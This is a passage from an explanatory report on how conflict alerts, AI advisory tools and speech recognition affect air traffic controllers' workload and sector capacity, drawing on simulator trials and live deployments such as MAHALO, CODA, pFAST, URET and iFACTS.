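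A controller may also forget a task they had put off. In *Remembering to execute deferred tasks in simulated air traffic control*, Wilson, Farrell and colleagues asked people to remember to resolve a conflict later while they handled other aircraft. Even an interruption that showed only a blank display made them slower to return to the conflict. Unlike a blank display, an advisory also gives the controller something new to think about.

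### Nuisance advisories and the "cry wolf" effect

Controllers have to read a nuisance advisory before they can dismiss it. Nuisance alerts can be common in existing systems. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined records from American control centers and towers and found that controllers did not respond to most alerts. When they did act, they usually did so before the alert went off. A follow-up, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts in en route centers were nuisances, as were 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was too low.

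If most alerts are useless, controllers might respond late to a real one or miss it, which may be a worse problem than wasted reading. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in real traffic in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*. They used the aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts to work out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, and how quickly. They found that 45 percent of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 percent between centers. If controllers had learned to ignore the system because of false alerts, the centers with the highest false-alert rates should have had slower or missing responses to true alerts.

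Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these alerts were true, and responses were no slower. The conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers 497 alerts at five facilities and also found no link between false alerts and losses of separation. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared, so they evidently did not depend on it.

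This is good evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect for conflict alerts, though five facilities are not many to compare. It is much weaker evidence about workload, because an aircraft's track can't show how long a controller spent looking at a false alert. It may not apply to AI advice either. Controllers can often check an alert independently because they can see the conflict coming on radar, but they may have no such check on advice to reroute a flight because of a forecast. Wickens and colleagues did find that when a conflict was harder to visualize, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less.

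The false-alert rate can also be far higher than 58 percent. In a West African system, reviewers classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). About one false alert a day takes up almost no working time, but a controller would have little reason to believe the next one. The researchers warn that controllers may disregard such alerts, especially if they sound the same as other alarms.

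Ignoring an unreliable tool can make the job easier. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As the display gave more false alerts, the students complied with it less and did better at the flying task. Controllers who report a comfortable workload with a new AI tool may therefore be ignoring it, so evaluators should check whether the controllers are still reading its advice.

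### Screen clutter

The Conflict Resolution Advisory put its suggestions in a text list away from the aircraft symbols. Each conflict took up two or more lines, and in 36 percent of cases the list had at least four lines when a new conflict appeared. More than half of the alerts in the second simulation came with only a notice that no suggestion was available. Notices that the time to use a suggestion had run out stayed up for 68 seconds on average. One stayed up for 43 minutes, probably because of a malfunction.

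Controllers disliked looking away from a conflict to read the list, and one said he would never use the tool for that reason. Putting the advice beside the aircraft on the screen could solve this, but it crowds the area controllers use most. Veyrié and colleagues point out that it can also make the assistant's suggestions hard to tell from other information. They favor putting the essentials near the aircraft and the rest elsewhere. Their own prototype had a separate display, which they describe as a compromise for research.

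Even a display meant to help people keep track of events can slow them down. Hodgetts (2015) tested two such aids in a simulation of naval decision-making, one that gave an overview of events over time and one that listed recent changes. Both had improved situation awareness in earlier work, but people using either one took longer to resume the task after an interruption. The list of changes may have slowed people down because it gave them more to read before they resumed.

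### Work that moves to someone else

Sending pilots text messages replaces talking with typing, and Kraut and colleagues cite research in which it also put more load on the eyes. A tactical controller who already spends most of the hour looking at the screen may not welcome that, even if messaging takes less time than talking.

A tool can also shift work from one person to another. In the second Fort Worth simulation, 9 percent of the alerts involved aircraft that were not in radio contact with the controller who saw the advice. To use the suggestion, that controller would have had to coordinate with whoever was talking to the pilot. A tool that finds conflicts earlier may reduce the tactical controller's work but give the planner more to examine and more telephone calls to make.

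### How sector capacity depends on seconds

A few extra seconds per aircraft matter because airspace planners use working time to set sector capacity. EUROCONTROL uses a method called CAPAN, which simulates a day's traffic in software. Like MITRE's model, it adds up preset task times, and it keeps separate totals for the tactical and planner controllers. A sector reaches capacity when a controller's recorded work fills 70 percent of the hour, or 42 minutes, according to Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*. The other 18 minutes allow for recovery and for work the simulation can't tie to a single event, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. EUROCONTROL arrived at 70 percent by adjusting the first studies against real-time simulations.

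Flynn, Benkouar and Christien (2003), in *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation*, give a simplified way to add up the time a controller's tasks take. They allow 43 seconds for each flight's routine work, 15 for each climb or descent, 70 for each conflict between crossing aircraft, and 10 for each conflict between aircraft on the same or opposite tracks. An hour with 40 flights, 20 height changes and five crossing conflicts therefore takes 2,370 seconds of work, or about 59 per flight. The number of flights again predicts workload poorly. In one sector run from Maastricht, work could fill 50 to 55 percent of the hour with as few as 29 flights or as many as 51.

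Other authorities use different limits. In ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025), a record of workshop questions and answers, an FAA representative says that the agency uses 90 percent because its automation relieves controllers of many other duties. A questioner says that Brazil and Saudi Arabia use 60 percent. The percentages aren't directly comparable because each is used with its own method of counting work. But if automation justifies a higher limit, analysts should avoid counting the same saving again as fewer seconds per aircraft.

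### A time budget for an advisory tool

The effect of a tool on this budget takes one line of arithmetic:

seconds per aircraft = base work − work saved + (advisories per aircraft × seconds to judge one)

The number of aircraft per hour is 42 minutes (2,520 seconds) divided by the controller's time per aircraft. In an illustrative case, each aircraft takes 60 seconds of the tactical controller's time without a tool. The tool saves nine seconds per aircraft but gives an average of 0.6 advisories per aircraft.

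| Seconds to judge one advisory | Seconds per aircraft | Aircraft per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60.0 | 42 |
| 8 | 55.8 | 45 |
| 15 | 60.0 | 42 |
| 20 | 63.0 | 40 |

The tool breaks even at 15 seconds, the nine seconds saved divided by 0.6. The averages from the two Fort Worth tests were 12.7 and 17.7 seconds, one below that point and one above it. Because those figures include waiting, they can't show whether the old tool would have saved time overall, but they do suggest that a 15-second break-even point is a realistic concern.

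Issuing fewer advisories would help as much as reading them faster. If each takes 20 seconds to judge, the tool breaks even at 0.45 advisories per aircraft. Useless advisories increase the time the others must save. If each advisory takes 15 seconds to judge, advisories must save an average of 15 seconds to break even, so if half are useless, the rest must save an average of 30 seconds each.

An error in the estimate could overload the sector. Suppose managers count the nine seconds saved but forget the time spent judging advisories. They would expect each aircraft to take 51 seconds and could raise capacity to 49 aircraft an hour. If judging an advisory takes 20 seconds, those 49 aircraft need more than 51 minutes of work, which uses up most of the time reserved for monitoring and recovery. The FAA representative at the ICAO workshop advised setting capacity cautiously after a change to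 more flexible routes until controllers have some experience with it, and that seems sensible for AI advisories too.

The planner needs a separate time budget. Suppose the planner spends 50 seconds on each aircraft and the tactical controller spends 60. A new tool saves the tactical controller six seconds per aircraft but adds 12 seconds to the planner's work. The tactical controller could then handle 46 aircraft an hour, but the planner could handle only 40, so the sector's capacity falls from 42 to 40 even though the tactical controller has less to do.

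### What the budget leaves out

An hourly average doesn't show peaks in workload. At 40 aircraft an hour, the example tool gives 24 advisories, which take eight minutes in total if each needs 20 seconds. That might be manageable if they were spread evenly, but a conflict adviser gives the most advisories when aircraft are converging, which is also when the controller is busiest. Three advisories in one minute would take up the controller's whole minute.

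The budget also gives every second the same weight. Analysts could add two seconds per advisory for the controller to resume the earlier task, which would lower the break-even judging time from 15 seconds to 13. The budget would still not distinguish an interruption during a quiet scan from one halfway through resolving a conflict.

Lost situation awareness is even harder to express in seconds, and it can look like a benefit. If a controller accepts each suggestion after a two-second glance, the time per aircraft in the example falls to 52.2 seconds and capacity rises to 48. Judging time may fall because practice has made the controller quicker, which a later section examines, or because the controller has stopped checking. A controller who has stopped checking will know less about the traffic when the tool makes a mistake, and will have more aircraft to sort out.

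## What have simulator trials of AI advice found?

A simulator trial can show whether a tool saves work when a time budget suggests it should, as long as the same controllers also handle similar traffic without the tool. Several prominent trials of AI advice only compare one version of the advice with another. This helps designers choose between versions but can't show that either is less work than no advice.

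### Early trials with imperfect advice

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied whether an aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft reduced the workload of experienced, fully qualified controllers. The simulation assumed Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots choose their own heading, height and speed and are mainly responsible for keeping clear of other aircraft. The controller manages the flow of traffic and intervenes only when two aircraft get too close.

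Controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with a reliable aid. In a second experiment, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

The drop in workload is good evidence that the aid helps Free Flight controllers, but their job is unusual. They spend much of their time looking for conflicts that pilots have created, so an aid that finds conflicts can save them a lot of work. Today's tactical controllers have themselves cleared many of the aircraft onto their present paths and already know where some of the conflicts will be, so the aid may save them less.

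How often can an aid be wrong before people do better without it? Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, pooled 12 studies of imperfect automation for the FAA. They estimated that automation starts to improve performance once it is right about 65 percent of the time, but the studies varied so much that the plausible range ran from 39 to 72 percent. The estimate is for performance, and workload may have a different threshold. It also depends on what counts as being right:

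reliability = (correct warnings + correct silences) / all cases

Suppose a conflict probe warns correctly of 30 conflicts, misses five and gives 45 false warnings. It is right in 37.5 percent of those 80 cases. If the count also includes 120 pairs of aircraft that passed at a safe distance and that the probe correctly ignored, it is right in 150 of 200 cases, or 75 percent. The controller sees the same 75 warnings either way, and only 40 percent of them are genuine.

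Rein and colleagues had this problem with the FAA's own conflict probe. Its reliability was above the plausible range when they generously counted cases where the probe correctly gave no alert, and below the range when they left those cases out. At the time, the FAA showed the probe's predictions only on the planner's display and was considering adding them to the tactical controller's. Controllers generally thought the probe gave too many false or nuisance alerts. An accuracy figure for an AI adviser has the same weakness, and means little unless the developer states how many easy cases it includes.

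Advice for traffic managers raises different problems because it rests on forecasts, which may be wrong even when the software is good. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, tested imperfect rerouting advice on 16 volunteers from the FAA's technical center. None had experience of traffic flow tools, and some were human factors researchers. In each run, a volunteer had four minutes to move five flights off a route closed by a storm, choosing among six alternative routes based on weather, congestion and delay. At the same time, the volunteer had to report overloaded sectors and deal with messages. Busier runs had 20 of these extra tasks instead of eight.

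In eight of the ten runs, a tool recommended either one route or three. A good version of the tool usually included the best route, and a poor version never did. Volunteers who had little else to do checked other routes and largely made up for poor advice, but it lowered their scores much more when they were busy.

After each run, the volunteers answered the six NASA-TLX questions on a scale from 1 to 10. In busier runs, ratings rose from 5.13 to 6.50 for mental demand, from 4.59 to 6.52 for time pressure and from 4.99 to 6.33 for effort. The quality of the advice made no significant difference to any of the six ratings. Volunteers with poor advice got worse results without reporting significantly more work, so workload ratings alone would not have revealed the problem. The researchers left the two runs without recommendations out of this analysis, so it can't show whether the tool saved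 effort.

Extra jobs increased mental demand, time pressure and effort more steeply when the tool recommended one route than when it recommended three, even though three routes take longer to read. This is probably because the tool displayed the details of every route it recommended, while volunteers had to look up any other route themselves and wait three seconds for the result. Recommending three routes instead of one therefore saved them two lookups. When a traffic manager has several options to compare, a tool may save more effort by collecting the facts about them than by choosing the best one.

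Half of the volunteers also saw three extra slides explaining when the tool's advice was reliable. In busy runs, they scored higher than the others. They also reported relying on the tool more when its advice was good, whereas the others relied on it about equally whether its advice was good or bad. That is a large benefit from a few minutes of training, but real traffic managers have their own habits to weigh against a tool's advice, and Woroch and colleagues wanted to repeat the experiment with them.

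### Advice in the controller's own style

Software can spare controllers from comparing two plans by proposing a plan that resembles their own. In the earlier MUFASA project, Hilburn and colleagues showed 16 controllers replays of their own past solutions, disguised as a computer's advice. The controllers accepted these more often, and responded faster, than they did with advice in a different style.

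A replay only works for a conflict that the controller has already solved, so a practical tool would have to learn the controller's style. The EU-funded MAHALO project tried this with 34 tactical controllers in Italy and Sweden. Westin, Borst and colleagues report the results for 32 of them in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, excluding two whose data contained errors. The Italian group averaged 21 years of experience and the Swedish group 16.5.

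Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the controller's own habits, group advice came from a machine-learning model trained on everyone's solutions, and optimized advice was designed to keep aircraft safely separated with little deviation from the planned path, regardless of how the controllers had solved the conflicts. Four to six weeks later, the controllers came back for 18 short runs, each with one conflict. The advice came with three levels of explanation. The lowest showed only the suggested heading, the middle one added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the highest added a sentence of text.

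MAHALO found little evidence that the style or explanation of the advice affected workload. Controllers rated their workload from 0 to 100 after every run. The researchers tested two traffic scenarios in each country for effects of the advice's style, its explanation and the two combined. One of these 12 tests was positive. In one Italian scenario, workload rose as the advice moved away from the controller's own style (p = 0.044), but no two kinds of advice differed significantly from each other. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one positive result would still be 46 percent.

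The simulation also made a workload effect hard to detect. An automated agent accepted aircraft, handed them off and issued the routine climbs and descents. There was no radio, and the simulator paused after each response while the controller filled in other ratings. Under those conditions even awkward advice adds little work. Every run in the main experiment included advice, so the results don't show whether advice of any kind was better than none.

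Controllers' reactions to the advice are more informative. In both Swedish scenarios, personal advice was among the best liked, roughly as expected, and in one, controllers also responded to it significantly faster than to group advice. But in one Italian scenario, controllers preferred the optimized advice and rated it as closer to their own style than the personal advice.

Part of the explanation is that the personalized advice did not match each controller's habits closely. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model for each controller, so they worked out each one's habits from six attempts at the same conflict. Across those attempts, most controllers varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far. A tool can't match a style that changes from one attempt to the next, and more data would only partly fix that.

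The optimized advice also differed between the two countries, aiming to keep the aircraft about seven nautical miles apart in Italy and more than ten in Sweden. Controllers whose own preferred margins were close to the optimized one generally responded better to the advice. Letting controllers set their preferred distance might therefore achieve much of what personalization is meant to, without the tool having to learn their preferences.

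Explanations had no significant overall effect on any measure, though responses tended to be less favorable with them. When the text states the intended separation, controllers can see at once whether it is wider or narrower than they would choose. Those who already preferred a similar separation didn't mind, but the others tended to change the advice more as they learned more about it. Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help controllers judge advice, which won't always make them agree with it. An explanation can therefore increase workload by prompting a correction, as well as reduce it by saving a check.

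### Explanations and brain signals

A more recent experiment did find that an explanation lowered workload, at least as measured by EEG. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues tested 21 people at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse, for *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2025). Eleven were experts with an average of 15 years of operational experience, mostly en route, and seven of them were instructors at the school. The other ten were students about to join a control center.

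The software used a genetic algorithm, which generates many possible sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the better ones, varies them and repeats. It compared the sets by how long any conflict lasted, how long the paths were and how many instructions the controller would have to give. In the plain version, participants saw only the best solution and the instructions for carrying it out. In the explained version, they also saw a heatmap that marked in green where each aircraft could safely go and in red where it could not. A controller could see, for instance, that one aircraft could either continue or turn left, while another had to turn.

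Participants did one warm-up scenario and one measured scenario with each version, and the whole session took less than an hour and a half. From eight electrodes, the researchers calculated

workload index = theta activity at the front of the head / alpha activity toward the back

Theta and alpha are slow brain rhythms. With more mental effort, theta at the front of the brain tends to rise and alpha toward the back to fall, which raises the index. The index was lower with the heatmap (p = 0.034), and the difference was about the same for experts and students.

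The heatmap accounts for 1.6 percent of all the variation in the workload index, but most of that variation came from differences between people. When each person is compared only with himself or herself, the heatmap accounts for about 22 percent of the remaining variation. However, Cartocci and colleagues ran the same analysis on four outcomes, and a standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. Neither the workload result nor the increase in willingness to use the tool (p = 0.048) meets that standard. They call the results exploratory.

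In interviews, however, experts ended up favoring the plain version. They worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen, hide important information and narrow their attention too much. Participants also thought the plain version led to faster decisions. They saw more use for the heatmap in training and planning, where there is time to study it.

Both results could be true. A heatmap of the safe paths may make one isolated conflict easier to think about and still make a busy screen harder to use. But a lower index could also mean that participants thought less about the solution because the green area looked reassuring. The researchers didn't record how fast or how accurately people resolved the conflicts, so we can't tell whether the heatmap made thinking easier or led people to check less. Everyone also worked with the software's advice, so the experiment tested the effect of adding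 a heatmap to AI advice and doesn't show the effect of introducing the advice itself.

The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its format. In a study by Fennedy and colleagues, which Cartocci and colleagues discuss, controllers valued explanations most when the advice conflicted with their own judgment or when they had to document a decision. If they already agreed with the advice, the explanation was often just more to read. The MAHALO results fit this, as do the workshop comments in which controllers asked for detail only on request.

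### An assistant that steps in when workload is high

CODA, the adaptive assistant, offers help only when it predicts that the controller will need it. The version tested in the project helped by handing some flights to an AI. The project held its final simulation in Madrid from March 17 to 21, 2025, and Bonelli (2025) presented the results in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*.

Four controllers from the international federation of controllers' associations took part. They handled realistic en route traffic and spoke by radio to people playing the pilots. A yellow circle marked each flight that the AI was managing. At a low level of automation, the controller had to approve each transfer. At a high level, CODA transferred the flights itself and the controller could take them back. Traffic built up steadily in one scenario, declined in another and came in two sudden bursts in the third.

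The controllers' mental workload did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this to the controllers still learning the system and having to monitor the aircraft that the AI was handling. But he also lists better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts at peak traffic.

If learning was the problem, workload should fall after some weeks of practice. Monitoring, though, lasts as long as the controller is responsible for the AI's flights, and experienced users may do just as much of it. One week of trials can't separate these two explanations, but repeated sessions could, especially if evaluators recorded how often controllers looked at the yellow-circled aircraft.

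Four people are also too few to rule out a real reduction. If CODA had no effect, each controller's workload would be as likely to go up as down, and all four would go down by chance about one time in 16. Counted this way, even a drop for all four controllers would not meet the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. More runs per controller would make each person's average steadier but would not increase the number of people in the sample.

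CODA was more positive on its own news page, where it announced that its validation work had shown "improvements in workload, stress, and fatigue". The announcement also covers a workshop and a smaller simulation held before the final one, so the improvement may come from that earlier work, or it may be too small to be significant. Bonelli's statement is the safer guide to the final simulation because it is specifically about that simulation.

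Workload usually falls after a peak whether or not anyone helps, and in a scenario with sudden bursts of traffic it almost certainly will. If a tool switches itself on at a peak, as CODA does, comparing the minutes before and after it intervenes would therefore make it look useful even if it did nothing. A fair test has to compare the same burst of traffic with and without the assistant. The forecasts also need checking, since Bonelli reports that predictions of workload and fatigue were reasonably good, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time.

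An earlier experimental system monitored controllers' decisions instead of their brain activity. When a controller had made too many decisions that complicated their own traffic, the system began to suggest how to resolve conflicts. According to *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, efficiency and safety improved compared with working unaided. But more of this support made participants more frustrated and less willing to accept it, and their workload ratings did not improve.

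In both cases, traffic outcomes improved but the controllers' work got no easier. The improvement could still be a good reason to buy the tool, but it doesn't justify giving controllers more aircraft, because the extra capacity depends on the tool saving effort, which nobody has yet shown. Bonelli expects CODA to allow more capacity, but the simulation showed no measurable change in the number of aircraft handled.

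### Assistants still being tested

Three other European projects are building assistants for different jobs. JARVIS includes a digital assistant for resolving conflicts, which ENAC and Airbus Defence and Space have tested at the school in Toulouse. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, the assistant is meant to help controllers fit new kinds of aircraft into existing traffic. Controllers have few habits for handling such aircraft, so they may welcome a suggestion more than they would for two airliners, but they would also find it harder to check. Researchers would need to measure workload to find out which effect matters more.

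TADA is an AI assistant for the busy airspace around airports. Its users are the approach controller, who does a tactical controller's job there, and the sequence manager, who plans the order of arrivals. It learns from records of what controllers have done. It proposes a path for each arriving flight, with heights, speeds and target times, shows the controller when to act, and warns when an aircraft strays from the path. In workshops, controllers said they wanted the automation to go no further than decision support.

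By August 2025, TADA had completed one of its three validation exercises and produced partial results in the form of a list of system requirements, according to CORDIS's *Terminal Airspace Digital Assistant*. The other two exercises were due by May 2026. Neither the list nor the workshops included workload measurements. Workload will need to be measured separately for the sequence manager and the approach controller, because a better order of arrivals for the manager may give the controller more precise times to meet. MAHALO also suggests a risk in learning from past records. Advice that reflects an average of many controllers may not closely match any of them, and in one Swedish scenario the group advice was the least liked of the three types.

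The DIALOG project's digital assistant helps controllers answer requests from pilots, such as a request for a different altitude. *Towards Digital Assistance in Air Traffic Control* (2026), by researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF and three universities, describes how it works. The software monitors the radio, identifies the request and gathers the information the controller needs to answer it. It also estimates the controller's workload from bodily signals and adjusts how it presents the information accordingly. The project runs until February 2027, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking.

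DIALOG mostly gathers facts and leaves the decision to the controller. The researchers who tested decision-triggered advice recommended this kind of help after their experiment, and it also seems to have helped the FAA's busy volunteers. If DIALOG's information is accurate, the controller avoids a search and has no competing plan to consider. But if the software misrecognizes the request, the controller has to notice that the information on the screen answers a different question.

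DIALOG's workload estimates will need an independent check. If the assistant simplified its display whenever bodily signals suggested high workload, and evaluators used the same signals to judge whether this helped, any error in the signals would affect both the display changes and the evaluation. Workload ratings or a secondary task would provide an independent measure.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognition that fills in an aircraft's label could save work in a simpler way. It spares the tactical controller some typing, and the only new task is checking the entry, because the tool doesn't suggest a plan for the controller to compare with their own.

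Speech recognition is also further along than most AI advice. European projects rate their tools on a nine-step scale of technology readiness. CODA was aiming for step 2, where a concept is taking shape, while the SESAR Joint Undertaking has tested speech recognition in real-time simulations at step 6, where developers demonstrate a working system in realistic conditions. In one simulation, the system used speech to fill in the forms for text messages to pilots, which aimed to reduce workload. In another, it highlighted the call sign of the aircraft that was speaking or being spoken to and kept a history of the commands, which was meant to improve situation awareness.

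The saving for each clearance is easy to work out:

seconds saved = typing time − checking time − (error rate × correction time)

In an illustrative case, typing an entry takes four seconds, checking one takes one second and correcting a wrong one takes six. If the software gets 5 percent of entries wrong, it saves an average of 2.7 seconds per clearance. A controller who issues 120 clearances in an hour saves more than five minutes. The software would have to get half of its entries wrong before the time saving disappeared.

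So even fairly poor software could save the controller time, unlike the conflict advice in the earlier time budget. Safety sets the limit on errors. At an error rate of 5 percent, the software would make six wrong entries in that hour, and if the controller overlooked just one in ten of them, a wrong height or heading would reach the system roughly every hour and 40 minutes. Controllers who type their own entries also make mistakes, so a trial should count the errors that remain with and without the software. It should also measure how much controllers check the entries, because a controller who never looks at them saves the most time.

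Simulations may overstate the performance of this technology more than that of other tools. Participants usually speak clearly, wear good microphones and use a limited set of call signs. An operations room has background noise, regional accents and colleagues who interrupt halfway through a clearance, each of which can raise the error rate. Controllers are also likely to speak faster under pressure, when correcting an error is most disruptive.

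### Which kinds of tool lowered workload?

Most of the participants had very little practice with the tool before their results counted.

| Trial | Participants | Time with the tool | Workload result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woroch and colleagues | 16 novices | One session of about 2.5 hours | Same with good and poor advice |
| Westin and colleagues | 32 controllers | 18 short runs | One weak effect in 12 tests |
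| Cartocci and colleagues | 11 experts, 10 students | Under 1.5 hours | Lower with a heatmap than without |
| Bonelli | 4 controllers | Within a five-day trial | No significant change |

By comparison, the FAA gave the controllers in its trial of workload measures a week to learn the new tools before testing began. Short exposure can distort results in either direction. Unfamiliar tools take longer to use, which makes them look worse than they will later. But they can also look better, because new users are alert and curious and haven't yet grown bored with checking or seen many of the tools' mistakes.

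The choice of participants also matters, because people who volunteer for a test of AI may like the idea more than their colleagues do. In the heatmap experiment, students were much more willing than experts to use the software and expected it to help them more, so a trial with only students would have overstated acceptance. There was no sign that the students also distorted the workload result. The 16 novices in the rerouting experiment are a bigger problem because they had no strategies of their own, and checking a recommendation is a different task for someone who already has a good idea of the answer.

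The best evidence of lower workload is for the reliable conflict aid tested by Metzger and Parasuraman, which took over the search for conflicts. Calculations also give good reason to expect lower workload from speech recognition that takes over typing. Tools that suggest what to do have a weaker record. Workload did not improve with CODA or with the advice triggered by controllers' decisions, and there was hardly any difference between kinds of advice in MAHALO. The heatmap lowered a measure of workload, but only compared with the same advice without the heatmap.

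This pattern makes sense because a tool that finds or records something removes a task, while one that proposes a solution adds the task of judging it. However, the pattern rests on few trials, and the conflict aid was tested on a job that was mostly searching, which favoured it. In a fairer test, the same tactical controllers would handle the same traffic three times, with conflict warnings alone, with warnings and suggested solutions, and with neither.

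## What happened when advisory tools entered live control rooms?

In the simulator trials of AI advice, controllers used a tool for a few hours or days. Older advisory tools have been used in live control rooms for years, and their introductions are the best long-run evidence available. Most of these tools predicted flight paths by ordinary calculation, not AI. The comparison is still useful because controllers had to read and judge the output, though a machine-learning tool may make less familiar errors.

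Control rooms often introduced advisory tools at the same time as electronic replacements for flight progress strips, the paper slips on which controllers note each flight's route, altitude and clearances. This makes it hard to separate the effects of the advice from those of losing the paper.

### Runway advice at Dallas/Fort Worth

The Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool (pFAST) advised the controllers who guide arrivals toward the runways at Dallas/Fort Worth. These controllers do a tactical controller's job in the airspace around the airport. pFAST added each aircraft's place in the landing order to its label on the radar screen. If it recommended a runway other than the usual one, the label showed that too, and the controller accepted or rejected the recommendation with a keyboard entry. Controllers still decided headings and speeds.

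*The Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool (pFAST) Human Factors Operational Assessment* (Lee and Sanford, 1998) describes six months of tests on live traffic in 1996. Eight controllers and a supervisor, with two occasional substitutes, used the tool in 25 arrival rushes, or about one a week. Observers also watched 12 rushes without it.

After the test rushes, controllers answered workload questions based on the NASA-TLX and reported no significant change. The airport handled more arrivals with the tool, so the effort per aircraft may have fallen. But Lee and Sanford mention questionnaires only for rushes with pFAST, so the comparison seems to depend on controllers' memory of their normal work.

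The observers did notice a change. They counted each time controllers consulted one another about the traffic:

| Subject | Exchanges per rush without pFAST | Exchanges per rush with pFAST |
|---|---|---|
| Runway assignments | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| Handoffs | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Altitude changes | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Flying through a colleague's airspace | 10.9 | about half as many |

There were also 7.5 exchanges per rush about keyboard entries and display problems, most of which presumably arose because the tool was new. Yet the controllers reported no more coordination than usual. Either the extra exchanges were too short to bother them, or the drop in requests to use a colleague's airspace made up for it. Questionnaires alone would not have revealed the change.

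Lee and Sanford suspect that being in a test made people talk more, and they expected the extra talk to decline as controllers got used to the tool. They give only averages for the whole trial, so readers can't tell whether it did.

Unlike typical users, most of the raters had spent years helping to develop pFAST, and they had helped to write the scale on which they gave it 7.82 out of 10 for acceptability. Their colleagues knew much less about it, and some blamed it for equipment problems that occurred while it was switched off. The trial also avoided some of the hardest conditions, because the facility could restrict testing when traffic or weather was a concern. Controllers used pFAST only for single rushes, so there was no period of reduced capacity to recover from.

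### A conflict probe in American en route centers

The User Request Evaluation Tool, or URET, came into much wider daily use. MITRE developed it with the FAA, mainly for the planner controller. It predicted conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and let the planner test a change of route or height before anyone issued it. It also replaced most paper strips with a list of flights on a screen.

The FAA first installed the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) at its Indianapolis center in January 1996, according to *Air Traffic Control*, a 1998 review by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. MITRE says the prototype at first checked for conflicts only when a controller asked, but soon checked continuously. *Analysis for Enabling Benefits at User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Field Sites* (Walker, 2004) lists how long ten centers took to go from first using the tool daily to using it in every sector.

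| Center | First daily use | Months to full use |
|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis and Memphis | 1997 | 24 |
| Kansas City | December 2001 | 9 |
| Cleveland | January 2002 | 8 |
| Chicago | February 2002 | 85 percent use after 23 |
| Washington | April 2002 | 16 |
| Jacksonville | August 2003 | 5 |
| Fort Worth | November 2003 | 4 |
| Minneapolis | December 2003 | 76 percent use after 5 |
| Denver | February 2004 | 5 |

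This table does not show a learning curve for controllers, because the last four centers had better training and more reliable software. In early versions, the list of flights sometimes vanished for a second or two when a new flight appeared. Controllers at the later centers also had to use URET once trained, while some earlier centers made it voluntary. The figures also don't show how long normal capacity took to return, since Walker reports no temporary limits on traffic.

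Training was itself a burden. The FAA had to delay URET at Atlanta because controllers said they had no staff to spare for training, according to Aviation Week's *Atlanta Controller Workload Forces Delay In URET Schedule*.

Walker is confident that URET reduced workload, because planners no longer had to sort, mark and update paper strips. That is plausible, and controllers at every center she visited liked getting rid of the strips. But her report contains no workload ratings, and she worked for the organization that had designed the tool. The GAO auditors looked at earlier FAA and MITRE evaluations, including controllers' experiences, but did not independently verify the performance data.

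The conflict advice was less popular than the list of flights. Many controllers did not monitor it systematically, and some found 20 minutes' notice too early to be useful. The list marked a flight as being in conflict without naming the other aircraft, so the controller had to look further to identify the problem. URET also showed muted alerts for paths that aircraft were not yet cleared to fly, which Walker records as "an unnecessary distraction". As in the simulator trials, controllers welcomed software that took over record-keeping more readily than software that gave them something to judge.

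Analysts examined 37 operational errors, mostly cases of aircraft getting too close, at the two prototype centers. Where the data were reliable, URET's warning came an average of seven minutes ahead, compared with about two for the ordinary conflict alert. Walker doesn't say whether anyone was using URET at the time, and its warnings couldn't have helped controllers who weren't looking at it.

Losing the paper strips also had a drawback. When a flight's route changed, the old system printed a new strip, a useful interruption that alerted the controller to the change. URET only updated the list, and some controllers went on planning around the old route until it was too late to avoid a problem with the traffic flow.

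<br>

The most important effect on workload was unplanned. As sectors became easier to run, centers more often staffed them with one person. The tactical controller then had to work alone with a planner's tool that had its own keyboard, trackball and display, and that warned of conflicts an average of 12 minutes ahead. In the FAA trial of workload measures, working without a planner raised controllers' ratings by about one point out of ten. So URET may well have cut the total work in a sector without reducing the remaining controller's workload.

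### iFACTS and a false start at Prestwick

NATS introduced iFACTS in the main control room at Swanwick, in southern England, in November 2011, according to the BBC's *Why air traffic control still needs the human touch*. NATS had expected to do so in the quiet season of 2008–9, according to FlightGlobal's *NATS demonstrates support system that can check for potential conflicts*. The system looks up to 18 minutes ahead and lets the tactical controller test a new height, heading or speed before giving it to the pilot. It also warns when an aircraft departs from its clearance. NATS planned for it to start as Swanwick changed from paper strips to electronic ones, according to FlightGlobal.

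NATS's *Automation and ATC* (2015) credits iFACTS with a significant improvement in safety in its first year. Elsewhere, NATS says the tool also freed up capacity and reduced delays. These are the operator's own claims, and they include no workload ratings or account of how long controllers took to get back to normal traffic, so we can't tell from them whether the first months were hard.

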